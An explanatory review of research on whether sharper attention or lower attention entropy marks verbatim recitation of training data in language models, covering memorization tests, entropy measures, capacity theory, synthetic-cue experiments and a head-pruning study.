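# Attention concentration and entropy as signatures of verbatim recitation

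## Recitation, attention weights and measures of concentration

A large language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The continuation is usually new, but sometimes it reproduces a passage from the model's training data word for word, such as a software licence, a Bible verse or somebody's phone number. This is called recitation, and it raises privacy and copyright problems.

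The obvious place to look for signs of recitation inside a model is attention, the mechanism through which the model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. During recitation, attention might be sharper than when the model writes new text, with nearly all of its weight on one or two earlier tokens, or it might concentrate on a few rare words in the prompt. If either pattern were reliable, someone with access to a model's internals could recognise recitation without searching the training data, which most developers do not publish.

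### Attention rows

Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which work in parallel, and a feed-forward network, which processes every position in the text on its own. For every position a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position t, the head takes the dot product of the query at t with the key at each position up to and including t, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length. That gives one score sⱼ for each visible position j. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

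aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The weights are positive and sum to one, and the head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors. An attention row is the full set of weights for one head at one position. The exponential makes sharp rows easy to produce, because a position whose score is 5 higher than another's gets about 148 times the weight.

Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the rows grow longer along the text and form a triangle when stacked. The first row has a single weight, which must equal one, and the tenth has ten. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, use texts of 64 tokens, so each head produces 64 rows. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, count 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, and 1,024 in Pythia-2.8B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. With 1,024 heads,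 a text of 64 tokens produces 65,536 rows, so any claim about "the attention" of a model is about some summary of them.

### Memorized, seen in training, or easy to guess

The studies of attention mostly take their definition of memorization from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. A string s (the continuation) is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains a k-token string p (the prefix) directly followed by s, and the model outputs s when given p under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so each prefix has exactly one continuation and the test has a yes-or-no result. In their example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable if the model produces it when given the first four words. A training sequence that passes the test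 is a memorized sequence.

The usual prefix lengths are 16, 32 and 50 tokens. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) gave the Pythia models the first 32 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence and checked whether the models reproduced the next 32. Much of the later work uses their public list of memorized sequences. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro keep the 32- and 50-token prefixes and add a 16-token one to catch shorter spans, each with a continuation of the same length.

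The choice of prefix length affects how many sequences a model recites. Carlini and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of their test sequences from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. (They deliberately over-sampled text with many copies in the training data, so only the contrast between these figures is meaningful.) A "non-memorized" sequence is therefore one that the model fails to recite from a prefix of the chosen length, and it might recite the same sequence from a longer prefix.

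The test also fails a continuation even if 31 of its 32 tokens are right, so Biderman and colleagues also report a memorization score, the share of continuation tokens that match the original text at the same position. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) shows that in Pythia the strict 32-token test lags behind memorization of single tokens, much of which happens early in training. A control group of "non-memorized" text can therefore contain near misses, which would tend to shrink any difference in attention between the groups. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a looser, probabilistic test that replaces greedy decoding with random sampling and counts a sequence as extracted when its probability reaches a chosen threshold.

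Memorization is easy to confuse with membership, which means only that a sequence was in the training data. Memorized sequences are members by definition, but very few members are memorized. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave the open model OLMo 2 32B 50-token prefixes from 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data, and it reproduced the next 50 tokens in 0.74% of cases. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) contrasts the two as evidence, since membership is a yes-or-no question while extraction yields the text itself. An attention pattern that marks members might therefore have nothing to do with recitation, because the model recites almost none of them.

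Highly regular text can also be mistaken for memorized text, because a competent model will continue it correctly whether or not it was in the training data. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a list that runs "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3", which a model can reproduce perfectly without having seen it in training. (The paper uses "recitation" only for memorized sequences with at least six copies in the training data, a narrower use than the one above.) Dentan and colleagues distinguish memorized sequences that the model guesses from those it recalls.

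A model can sometimes complete a passage correctly without having memorized it. When Carlini and colleagues gave their test prompts to GPT-2, which had a different training set, it completed about 6% of them correctly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size that had trained on the text. Cooper and colleagues made a closer comparison by matching their 5,000 training passages with 5,000 from Wikipedia entries dated after the model's training cutoff. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, while the expected rate for text it could not have memorized was 1.84%. At 50 tokens, that baseline fell to 0.04%, all of it from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data. Cooper and colleagues conclude that a sequence can be called memorized only if it is more probable than comparable unseen text ever is.

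Studies of attention generally use the plain greedy test, which does not screen out guessable text. This is a serious weakness because predictable text can concentrate attention even when it isn't memorized. In a counting sequence, for example, a head is likely to attend strongly to the previous number even if the model never saw that sequence in training. If the memorized sets contain more text of this kind than the control sets, attention will look sharper on memorized text for reasons unrelated to memorization. Using long continuations and equally predictable controls helps reduce this problem.

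### Four measures of a sharp row

Take a row with weights a₁ to aₙ over n visible positions. Four numbers are in common use, all with natural logarithms here.

- Attention entropy is H = −Σ aⱼ log aⱼ. It is 0 when one position has all the weight and reaches its maximum, log n, when all positions have equal weight.
- The largest weight is simply max aⱼ.
- The saturation rate is the share of rows whose largest weight exceeds a threshold. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro use 0.95, and report counts of such rows as well as rates per head.
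- The divergence from a uniform row is D = Σ aⱼ log(aⱼ / (1/n)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the row and one with weight 1/n everywhere. Since the weights sum to one, the log n comes out of the sum and D = log n − H.

Here are all four measures for a sharp row, with weights 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and a diffuse one, with weights 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. With four positions, log n is 1.39.

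| Measure | Sharp row | Diffuse row |
|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | 0.17 | 1.28 |
| Largest weight | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Saturated (above 0.95)? | yes | no |
| Divergence from uniform | 1.22 | 0.11 |

The saturation rate over this pair is 50%.

The measures agree on single rows as clear as these, and for a fixed n the divergence orders rows in exactly the reverse of entropy. Averages over many rows can disagree. For example, a head with 64 visible positions that puts all its weight on one position in every tenth row and spreads it evenly in the others would have a mean entropy of 3.74 and a saturation rate of 10%. A head that puts 0.90 on one position in every row and spreads the remaining 0.10 evenly over the other 63 would have a mean entropy of only 0.74 but would never saturate. The second head is therefore far sharper by entropy but less sharp by saturation, so a finding based on one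 measure has to be checked before it is applied to the other.

Papers also differ in what they average. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro average a head's entropy over all positions and all sequences. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) uses only the row at the last position and averages over the heads of a layer. Both call the result attention entropy. The two values can differ a good deal on the same text, if only because the last row covers the most positions and so has the highest upper limit on its entropy.

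The divergence can also mislead, though less seriously, when texts differ in length. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) compares each row with a uniform row over all T tokens of the text, including later tokens, whose weight is necessarily zero. Each row therefore scores log T − H. The first row of a 64-token text scores 4.16, the highest possible value, although its single weight has to be one. Compared with a uniform row over only its visible positions, it would score 0. This choice of baseline adds a constant to each text's average that depends only on the text's length, so it doesn't affect comparisons between texts of equal length but can be mistaken for a difference in sharpness when lengths differ.

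Attention sinks also affect all four measures. These are positions, usually the first, that draw heavy attention regardless of which token is there, so they can make a row look concentrated on any text.

### A confident prediction is not a sharp row

In this literature, "entropy" can also mean the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, −Σ p(v) log p(v), where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the vocabulary. This measures how uncertain the prediction is, whereas attention entropy measures how widely one head spreads its weight over earlier positions.

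Two earlier studies found lower next-token entropy on memorized text. Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, averaged entropy over 10,000 sentences in Pythia models of several sizes. Entropy was lower at each token for memorized sentences, and it rose abruptly when a model began to produce unmemorized tokens. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, summed entropy over the whole continuation in GPT-Neo 1.3B and also found much lower values on memorized samples.

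This result is expected, because the greedy test comes close to selecting for low next-token entropy. If the model's top choice has a probability of one half at every step, and these probabilities are accurate, the chance that the top choice is right 32 times in a row is about one in four billion. The model is therefore confident on nearly all sequences that pass the test.

The test does not constrain attention as directly. The other heads, the feed-forward networks and all the later layers come between any one row and the prediction. A head can put 0.99 of its weight on a comma and have almost no effect on the next word predicted. Weak evidence from many diffuse rows can also combine to make a prediction nearly certain.

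In at least one measured case, attention entropy and next-token entropy did not move together. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro switched off 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL. In the remaining heads, mean attention entropy was about 0.10 higher on memorized sequences than on non-memorized ones. Yet the predictions were more decided on the memorized sequences, where the gap between the two highest logits (the raw scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities) averaged 3.86, against 1.76. A model with most of its heads removed is hardly typical, but this case is enough to show that attention entropy can't be inferred from next-token entropy, and the results of Chen and colleagues leave the question about attention open.

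### Reading and writing

Attention can be recorded in two situations, and it is not always clear which one a published comparison is based on. In the first, called teacher forcing, the researcher feeds the model a complete text and collects the attention rows for all positions in one pass. The model still predicts each next token, but its predictions do not affect the text. Zaree and colleagues use this method, which is necessary for testing whether a given document was in the training data. In the second situation, the model receives only a prefix and generates the rest itself, adding each chosen token to the context for the next.

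When a model recites a text, its attention rows are the same as when it reads that text as input, apart from rounding errors. The row at position t depends only on the tokens up to t, and these tokens are the same in both cases.

For all other texts, the two recordings diverge at the first token where the model's choice differs from the original, so a researcher who wants a control group has to pick one. Rows over the original continuation keep the source of the text constant, but that continuation contains at least one token, and often many, that the model did not rank first. The comparison then mixes recitation with agreement between the text and the model's predictions. Rows over the model's own greedy output avoid this problem because every token in it was the top choice. However, greedy output from small models tends to repeat itself, and Dentan and colleagues observe that repeated passages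 also produce strong attention, visible as diagonal lines in the triangle of rows.

Of the two comparisons, only the one with the model's own output directly tests whether attention is sharper when a model recites than when it writes something new. A difference measured over original continuations is weaker evidence, because part of it may come from words to which the model assigned low probability.

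## What theory and small trained models predict

One simple reason to expect sharp attention during recitation is that a model has to distinguish the memorized sequence from everything else it has learned, and one distinctive word in the prefix may be enough to do so. A head that puts nearly all its weight on that word passes on the word's value vector almost undiluted, whereas a diffuse head mixes it with the value vectors of dozens of irrelevant tokens. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro make an argument of this kind based on mathematical results about how much attention heads can memorize, but those results support it less than one might expect.

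### The score margin behind a saturated row

How far ahead does one position have to be for a row to saturate? Suppose a row has n visible positions, and that one score is higher than the others by a margin m while the others are all equal. The softmax then gives the leading position a weight of

a = exp(m) / (exp(m) + n − 1)

The weight on the cue exceeds 0.95 when exp(m) is greater than 19(n − 1), so the margin m must be greater than ln(19(n − 1)). That is about 6.8 with 50 visible positions and about 9.2 with 500, and each further doubling of the length adds about 0.7. A head with a constant margin of 6.8 would put 0.95 of its weight on the cue in a 50-token text but only 0.65 in a 500-token text, so attention saturates less easily in long texts.

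In practice the other scores are not equal, and a single score close to the highest can prevent saturation. If the second-highest score is within ln 19 (about 2.9) of the highest, the largest attention weight can't exceed 0.95, however low the remaining scores are.

*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) connects this competition between scores to memory by showing that softmax attention has the same update rule as a modern Hopfield network. A Hopfield network is a model of associative memory that stores a set of patterns and, given an approximate version of one, returns the stored pattern that fits it best. In attention, the keys are the stored patterns and the query is the approximate one. A sharp row is a successful retrieval in this theory, and a single update is typically enough to retrieve a pattern that is well separated from the rest. If several stored patterns resemble one another,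 the network can return a blend of them.

However, the stored patterns here are the keys, which a language model computes from the tokens in the current context. A memorized passage from the training data is stored in the model's weights instead. The theory therefore explains how a head could pick out one word of the prompt, but some other step has to turn that word into the next word of the memorized text.

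### Attention layers that memorize on their own

Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, asked how many examples a single attention layer can memorize without a feed-forward network. Each example has n context vectors, one query vector and an arbitrary label. The layer has H heads, whose keys and queries have dimension d_h. Mahdavi and colleagues proved that weights exist that let the layer memorize at least H(r − 1) + 1 examples, where r is the smaller of n and d_h. With eight heads, 32 context vectors and d_h = 64, this lower bound is 249 examples. The theorem assumes that each example's context vectors are linearly independent, and that any n of the query vectors are too.

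The proof adds heads one at a time and assigns r − 1 new examples to each. A head can have whatever attention weights are required on its own examples, sharp or diffuse. But it also processes all the other examples, where it could disturb what the rest of the layer has stored. To prevent this, the proof adds a component to the head's scores that is zero on its own examples and gives the context vectors in every other example distinct scores. Scaling up this component saturates the head on those other examples, so it passes on only one context vector from each, regardless of how the rest of its weights change.

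In this construction, then, a head saturates on the examples it does *not* store. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's reading is close to the reverse, since they attribute the capacity to sharp attention that retrieves particular tokens. (Mahdavi and colleagues also note that their definition of memorization differs from "associative memory" in the Hopfield sense.)

Trained layers behaved much as the proof suggests. Mahdavi and colleagues found that trained layers with four and eight heads could perfectly memorize about 550 and 1,300 examples, respectively, of artificial data with 100 possible labels. They counted a head as saturated on an example if one weight exceeded 0.99. Most heads were saturated on most examples, but almost every example had at least one head that was not. Saturation was therefore common in these layers, but because they had memorized every example, the experiment can't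 show whether it is any more common on memorized inputs than on new ones.

*Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre, 2025) extended the theory to contexts of any length. The earlier theorem holds only when the context has fewer tokens than the model has embedding dimensions, which is unrealistic for most current language models. The paper proved that one attention layer can store at least Hd_h + d associations, where H is the number of heads, d_h is the dimension of each head and d is the embedding dimension. Each association pairs a whole input sequence with one correct next token. A layer with 16 heads of dimension 64 and an embedding dimension of 1,024 could therefore store at least 2,048 associations, enough for 64 continuations of 32 tokens each.

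This proof also works without sharp attention rows. It requires the attention outputs for different sequences to be linearly independent, so that one output matrix can map each output to its sequence's next token. Diffuse rows can meet this condition because a weighted average over the whole context differs from one sequence to the next.

Fully concentrated attention may even hinder memorization. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites a result that a transformer with one layer and one head can memorize sequences with softmax attention but not with hardmax, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring token. This may be because, with hardmax, the rest of the network cannot distinguish two prefixes that share their last token and their top-scoring token, whereas a softmax average includes every token.

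### Full transformers have other options

An attention-only model has to store everything in its attention layer, but a full transformer may store most of the text in its feed-forward networks. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that a transformer can memorize the next token for N sequences with a number of parameters that grows roughly as the square root of N. Their results suggest that self-attention identifies the input sequence efficiently and that the feed-forward network becomes the bottleneck when every token needs its own label. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) proposes a similar hypothesis for small trained transformers, in which attention outputs make the sequences linearly separable and the feed-forward network completes the memorization. Experiments with frozen attention weights,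 including those in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), also point to feed-forward storage.

Dana and colleagues compared the two kinds of storage in small models with equal numbers of parameters. The attention-only models performed better, which Dana and colleagues attribute to the feed-forward networks being harder to train. They expect large language models, which train for much longer, to be able to use the feed-forward networks' greater capacity.

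If attention only has to tell sequences apart, it doesn't have to be sharp. The cue may also consist of several tokens. A head that divides its weight equally between two cue tokens gives each of them 0.5, so the row can't saturate. Separate heads could instead attend to one cue token each, so saturation would depend on how attention to the cue tokens is divided among heads.

Repetitive text can produce sharp attention even when the model hasn't memorized it, and induction heads are one cause. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, 2025) found that models form induction heads even when their key and query weights stay frozen at random initial values. This kind of attention evidently doesn't require training the attention scores on any particular text.

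### Synthetic sequences with planted cues

Nobody knows in advance which words of a real prefix a model relies on. In the master's thesis *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, Álvarez Lucendo (2026) avoided this problem by training two small GPT-2-style transformers on artificial sequences with planted cues. One model had a single layer and about 6 million parameters, and the other had four layers and about 24 million. Both had eight heads per layer. In the standard setting, each sequence had a random 50-token prefix and a 50-token continuation, and the model was trained only to predict the continuation. Training continued until the model could reproduce every continuation exactly under greedy decoding.

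Álvarez Lucendo's thesis starts with a model trained on 250 passages of Wikipedia text mixed with 250 random sequences. The model memorized the Wikipedia text faster than random sequences over a vocabulary of 10 tokens, but more slowly than random sequences over 10,000. Álvarez Lucendo attributes this to how easily the model can identify which sequence it is in. With 10,000 possible tokens and only 250 random sequences, almost any single token is enough to identify the sequence. Neither structure nor predictability explains the result, because the sequences over 10,000 tokens are the most random.

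A more controlled experiment fixed the information in the prefix at 240 bits and varied how many tokens carried it. The five settings ranged from 120 tokens with a vocabulary of 4 (2 bits per token) to 24 tokens with a vocabulary of 1,024 (10 bits per token). Each dataset had 2,000 sequences, with continuations of the same length and vocabulary. The model memorized sequences faster when their prefixes had fewer and more distinctive tokens, so the number of bits alone did not determine how fast it learned.

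With the largest vocabulary (1,024 tokens), two tokens from a sequence are almost always enough to identify it. One is usually not enough, because about two of the other 1,999 sequences have the same token in the same place. With the smallest vocabulary (4 tokens), it takes ten tokens to narrow the possibilities as far.

The more distinctive prefixes were also shorter, so the experiment can't separate the effect of distinctiveness from that of having fewer positions to search. When the model predicts the first token of the continuation, a single key needs a margin of about 6.1 to saturate a row over 24 positions and about 7.7 over 120, so the shorter length could explain part of the speed-up.

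### Conditioning levels and K-arity

Álvarez Lucendo then varied the rule that links the prefix to the continuation. A random lookup table generated each continuation token from a few inputs, and a dataset's conditioning level depends on what those inputs are:

- At Level 0, the previous token and the current position determine the next token, so the model can ignore the rest of the prefix.
- At Level 1, the model also needs one prefix token at a fixed place, such as position 5.
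- At Level 2, it needs one earlier token whose place changes with the current position. It may always be two tokens back, for example, or follow a fixed but random assignment.

An automatic check discarded any dataset that a simpler rule could also explain. With 6,000 sequences and a vocabulary of 100, both models memorized Level 0 first, then Level 1 and then Level 2. The order held for datasets of 500 to 24,000 sequences and for vocabularies of up to 1,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, Levels 1 and 2 no longer differed, and both took about 2,300 training steps. Álvarez Lucendo suggests that almost every prefix token is then unique, so it hardly matters which one the model uses.

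A related measure, K-arity, counts how many prefix tokens the model must combine to determine the next token. Models memorized datasets with K = 1 fastest, then K = 2, then K = 3.

These orderings fit the idea that simple cues help, but the harder datasets also contain more to learn. The Level 0 table has at most 5,000 entries (100 previous tokens times 50 positions), while the tables for Levels 1 and 2 can have up to 500,000. Each step up in K multiplies the possible entries by the size of the vocabulary. Álvarez Lucendo also reports that single-token frequencies were nearly identical across the levels, but the harder levels had far more varied three-token sequences. Some of the slowdown may therefore reflect the number of associations rather than the difficulty of finding the cue.

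### What the attention maps look like

The attention maps are the most useful part of the thesis for the question of sharp attention. Álvarez Lucendo averaged the attention weights over all training sequences and took the highest value across heads for each pair of positions. In the one-layer model, information can move between positions only through attention, so the model has to retrieve any cue from the prefix in a single step.

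The maps closely matched the planted rules. When the cue was at position 5 or position 20, a single bright column appeared at that position for every token of the continuation. When the cue was a fixed distance back, the map showed a diagonal, and when the cue depended on the position modulo 10, bright spots recurred at regular intervals. In the deeper model, similar patterns appeared in the first layer but not clearly in the second.

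The weights themselves are modest, as the colour scales of the maps show.

| Attention map | Highest weight, approximately |
|---|---|
| One-layer model, Levels 1 and 2 | 0.20 |
| Deeper model, first layer, Levels 0 to 2 | 0.35 |
| One-layer model, K = 1 | 0.60 |
| One-layer model, K = 2 | 0.16 |
| One-layer model, K = 3 | 0.08 |
| Natural text | 0.06 |

None of these weights is near 0.95. Halfway through the continuation, a row covers about 75 positions, so a weight of 0.20 corresponds to a score margin of about 2.9 and a weight of 0.60 to about 4.7, while saturation would require about 7.3. At Level 1 the cue is in the same place in every sequence, so if a head always saturated on it, the average over sequences would show that. These models recited their training sequences perfectly, so exact recitation doesn't require a saturated row on the cue.

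However, the maps show only the weight that continuation tokens give to the prefix. At Levels 1 and 2 the rule also uses the previous token, which usually lies in the continuation, so some rows could have saturated on that token without it appearing on the map. The K = 1 rule doesn't use the previous token, which may be why its map has the highest peak.

Álvarez Lucendo attributes the fainter maps at K = 2 and K = 3 to the cues sharing the fixed total weight of an attention row. That can't be the whole explanation, because an even split of the 0.60 peak would leave 0.30 for each of two cues and 0.20 for each of three, but the maps show only 0.16 and 0.08. The model also had eight heads, so a different head could have attended to each cue. Because the K = 3 map was noisy, Álvarez Lucendo suspects that the model had found other shortcuts.

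There is also no comparison with text the model had not memorized. A head that always attends to position 5 would presumably do so for a new random prefix too. In that case, the map would show the rule the model had learned but wouldn't distinguish recitation from other output.

Álvarez Lucendo also cautions that the maps show where the weight goes but not whether the prediction depends on it, and that the pattern could be a consequence of memorization instead of its cause. Settling this would require interventions such as switching off particular heads. The contrast between layers is also weak evidence about where the model uses the cue, because by the second layer each position already contains information from many others.

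### Identifiers in natural text

The effect of planted cues disappeared in natural language. Álvarez Lucendo built two datasets from Wikipedia text, one in which a fixed prefix position held a token unique to each sequence and one without any such position. The model memorized both at nearly the same rate. In another test, the same continuations followed the original prefix, a translated prefix, or a translated prefix with a unique identifier inserted at a fixed position, and the learning curves again largely overlapped. Two further comparisons, one using multilingual text and the other groups of paraphrases, also found no difference.

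Attention spread over many prefix positions rather than concentrating on the inserted identifier, with weights of no more than about 0.06, much as in the K = 3 map. Álvarez Lucendo suggests that ordinary text contains so many overlapping clues that one more hardly matters, but accepts that the results are equally compatible with the theory failing outside synthetic data.

This counts against the idea that attention concentrates on a few rare words during recitation, because the identifier was as distinctive as a token can be and the model apparently did not need it. However, the models were tiny and trained repeatedly on small datasets. At least one larger pretrained model, GPT-Neo 125M, does have a head that favours rare tokens.

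### Random strings and short prefixes

In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) studied recall in much larger models, including Pythia, Phi and Llama 2 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They trained the models repeatedly on random strings of letters, mostly 1,024 tokens long. Random strings have no grammar or meaning to guess from, so a model can only do better than chance by memorizing.

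Speicher and colleagues tested how much context recall requires by keeping the last k tokens before a given position and replacing everything earlier with random letters from the same alphabet. They did this ten times for each position and counted the prediction as correct if the right letter was the most frequent answer. After 30 passes over a string drawn from a 26-letter alphabet, Pythia-1B got close to 100% of the letters right from prefixes shorter than 5 to 10% of the string, or at most about 50 to 100 tokens. Recall required longer prefixes for smaller alphabets, and shorter ones as training went on.

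In principle, even fewer tokens would be enough. Three letters from a 26-letter alphabet have 17,576 possible combinations, so most three-letter sequences occur only once in a string of 1,024 letters. With a seven-letter alphabet, it takes sequences of about five letters. This matches the finding that the models memorized strings from larger alphabets faster. It also resembles the 240-bit experiment, except that the tokens identify a location in a string instead of one sequence among many.

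Speicher and colleagues changed the strings so that short prefixes predicted the next letter better, but this alone did not make the strings easier to memorize. That result counts against Álvarez Lucendo's hypothesis, at least as a general law.

Recall also depended on the distant context, though less specifically. It dropped when a single repeated token replaced the earlier text, and dropped drastically when that text was removed entirely. Changing the length of the random filler made no difference as long as some remained. The model seems to use the distant tokens to identify which letters the string uses, and the nearby ones to find its place in the string.

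The results of Speicher and colleagues suggest where attention weight might go during recitation, though they did not measure attention. A model that uses the last few letters to track its position in a memorised string could have one head that spreads its attention over several recent tokens, or several heads that each attend sharply to one of them. Sharp attention to a nearby token would be hard to recognise as a sign of recitation, because some heads may attend to the previous token on any text.

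The pattern may also depend on the architecture and on earlier training. Models that started from random weights could not recall letters from short prefixes, which suggests that the pretrained models had learned to favour recent tokens. GPT-2 and OPT, which give every absolute position its own learned vector, relied much more on a token's place in the string. Changing the content of the distant context hardly mattered for these models, as long as the remaining tokens kept their positions. A GPT-2 model could therefore recite the same passage as a Pythia model while attending to different tokens.

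## Measured attention entropy on memorized and non-memorized text

Theory and small models do not establish whether a large pretrained model attends more sharply when it recites. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured this in October 2026, in what appears to be the only study so far to report attention entropy on recited text. They found slightly lower entropy and considerably more saturation on memorized sequences than on non-memorized ones. However, memorized text also tends to be more predictable, and they did not control for predictability.

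The study covers GPT-2-XL, Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, but measures attention only in the first two because computing resources were limited. For each Pythia model, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro sampled 20,000 sequences from the public list that Biderman and colleagues compiled. For GPT-2-XL, they ran the greedy test on every sequence in OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of the unreleased web text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and found between 4,800 and 5,590 memorized sequences, depending on the prefix length. Each control set has the same number of non-memorized sequences from the same corpus.

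### Entropy and saturation in the full models

In Pythia-2.8B, mean attention entropy per head was about 2.08 on memorized sequences and 2.21 on non-memorized ones, a difference of 0.1325, or 6.0%. In GPT-2-XL, the means were 1.27 and 1.30, a difference of 0.0222, or 1.7%. Saturation differed much more, with saturated rows 1.40 times as frequent on memorized text in Pythia-2.8B and 1.76 times as frequent in GPT-2-XL.

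The paper gives no standard deviations, confidence intervals or significance tests. With thousands of sequences in each group, even a small difference between means could be statistically reliable without being useful for recognising recitation in a single text. Suppose that mean entropy in Pythia-2.8B follows a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between sequences. A cut-off halfway between the two means would then sort about 55% of sequences correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. With a standard deviation of 0.13, it would sort about 69% correctly.

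GPT-2-XL has the larger gap in saturation but the smaller gap in entropy, partly because saturated rows are uncommon. If the published counts cover all 20,000 sequences, the average head in Pythia-2.8B saturates about 1.1 times per memorized sequence and 0.8 times per non-memorized one. In a 64-token text, the extra 0.3 saturated rows could lower mean entropy by only about 0.01. Most of the 0.13 difference in mean entropy must therefore come from rows that are somewhat sharper on memorized text but don't reach the saturation threshold.

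### Agreement between heads and logit margins

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also counted how often rows from different heads have their largest weight on the same position, which they call cross-head agreement. Among saturated heads, agreement was much higher on memorized text. They interpret this as many heads retrieving the same token and together pushing the model towards the memorized continuation.

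This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the number of pairs that could agree grows roughly with the square of the number of saturated heads. With 1.76 times as many saturated heads, there would be about three times as many agreeing pairs even if each pair were no more likely to agree. Heads can also agree because they attend to the same attention sink.

The last measurement is the logit margin, the gap between the model's two highest logits. It averaged 8.79 on memorized sequences and 2.01 on non-memorized ones in Pythia-2.8B, and 7.68 and 2.02 in GPT-2-XL. A margin of 8.79 means the top token is about 6,600 times as probable as the second most likely token, while a margin of 2.01 means it is about 7 times as probable.

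The greedy test makes a large difference in margins likely, but it is still informative that the margins differ by a factor of about four while the attention entropies differ by only a few percent. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, a 2026 study of reasoning models, plotted the two kinds of entropy against each other token by token and found them related but not equivalent.

### Removing heads

The main aim of the study was to suppress recitation by removing attention heads that a model can do without. To find them, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro attached a gate to the output of every head and kept the model's own parameters frozen. Each gate has a learned value α. The gate is open if σ(α) is above 0.5, where σ is the logistic function, and otherwise it sets the head's output to zero. They trained the gates to minimise

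max(0, L_gated − L_full) + λ Σ σ(α)

where L_full and L_gated are the prediction losses of the full and gated models, the sum runs over all heads, and λ is 0.0001. The first term penalises the gated model for predicting worse than the full one, and the second adds a small cost for every head that stays active.

Training ran for 1,000 steps on text from either WikiText-103, a benchmark made up of Wikipedia articles, or LAMBADA, a benchmark in which a model has to predict the last word of a passage. The final evaluation used separate text from the same benchmark.

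With WikiText as the benchmark, this procedure removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL. The number of sequences the model recited from a 32-token prefix fell 91.5%, from 5,540 to 473. Its perplexity on WikiText, a measure of prediction error, improved from 10.08 to 9.16. As a control, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed the same number of heads at random and averaged the results of five runs. The table shows how many sequences each model recited from a 32-token prefix.

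| Model | Heads removed | Full model | After gated pruning | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 | 473 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 2,875 | 4,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 3,500 | 4,751 |

Removing heads at random suppressed recitation about as much, but it damaged the models badly. GPT-2-XL's perplexity rose to 146.82, and the Pythia models' perplexities rose from about 7 to about 18. Choosing the heads carefully therefore protects ordinary predictions, but much of the drop in recitation seems to come from removing so many heads, whichever ones they are.

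Pruning for LAMBADA removed fewer heads and had a smaller effect. GPT-2-XL lost 558 heads and still recited 1,133 sequences from a 32-token prefix. In the random control for this condition, the GPT-2-XL counts (140, 330 and 910 at the three prefix lengths) are identical to those in the WikiText condition, where 171 more heads were removed. Averages over different random selections are unlikely to match at all three lengths, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying mistake. The Pythia counts differ between the two conditions.

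A single wrong token is also enough to break exact recitation. If a model that recites every sequence starts to get each token wrong with an independent probability of 7.4%, it will fail on 91.5% of 32-token continuations. A large drop in exact recitation is therefore poor evidence that the removed heads had any special role in it.

### How the two measures came to disagree

Pruning changed attention in the remaining heads as well. In the table below, the saturation ratio is the number of saturated rows on memorized text divided by the number on non-memorized text.

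| Model | Mean entropy, memorized | Mean entropy, non-memorized | Difference | Saturation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, full | 2.08 | 2.21 | −6.0% | 1.40 |
| Pythia-2.8B, pruned | 3.65 | 3.69 | −1.2% | 1.22 |
| GPT-2-XL, full | 1.27 | 1.30 | −1.7% | 1.76 |
| GPT-2-XL, pruned | 3.53 | 3.43 | +3.1% | 1.32 |

Attention became much more diffuse on both kinds of text after pruning, and the loss of sharp heads can't fully explain this. On memorized text, the entropies of all active heads in GPT-2-XL added up to 1,527.66 before pruning and 1,663.92 afterwards, even though 729 heads no longer contributed. The entropy of the 471 surviving heads must therefore have risen by at least 0.29 on average. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that removing heads changes the input to later layers, which then attend less sharply, but they did not test this.

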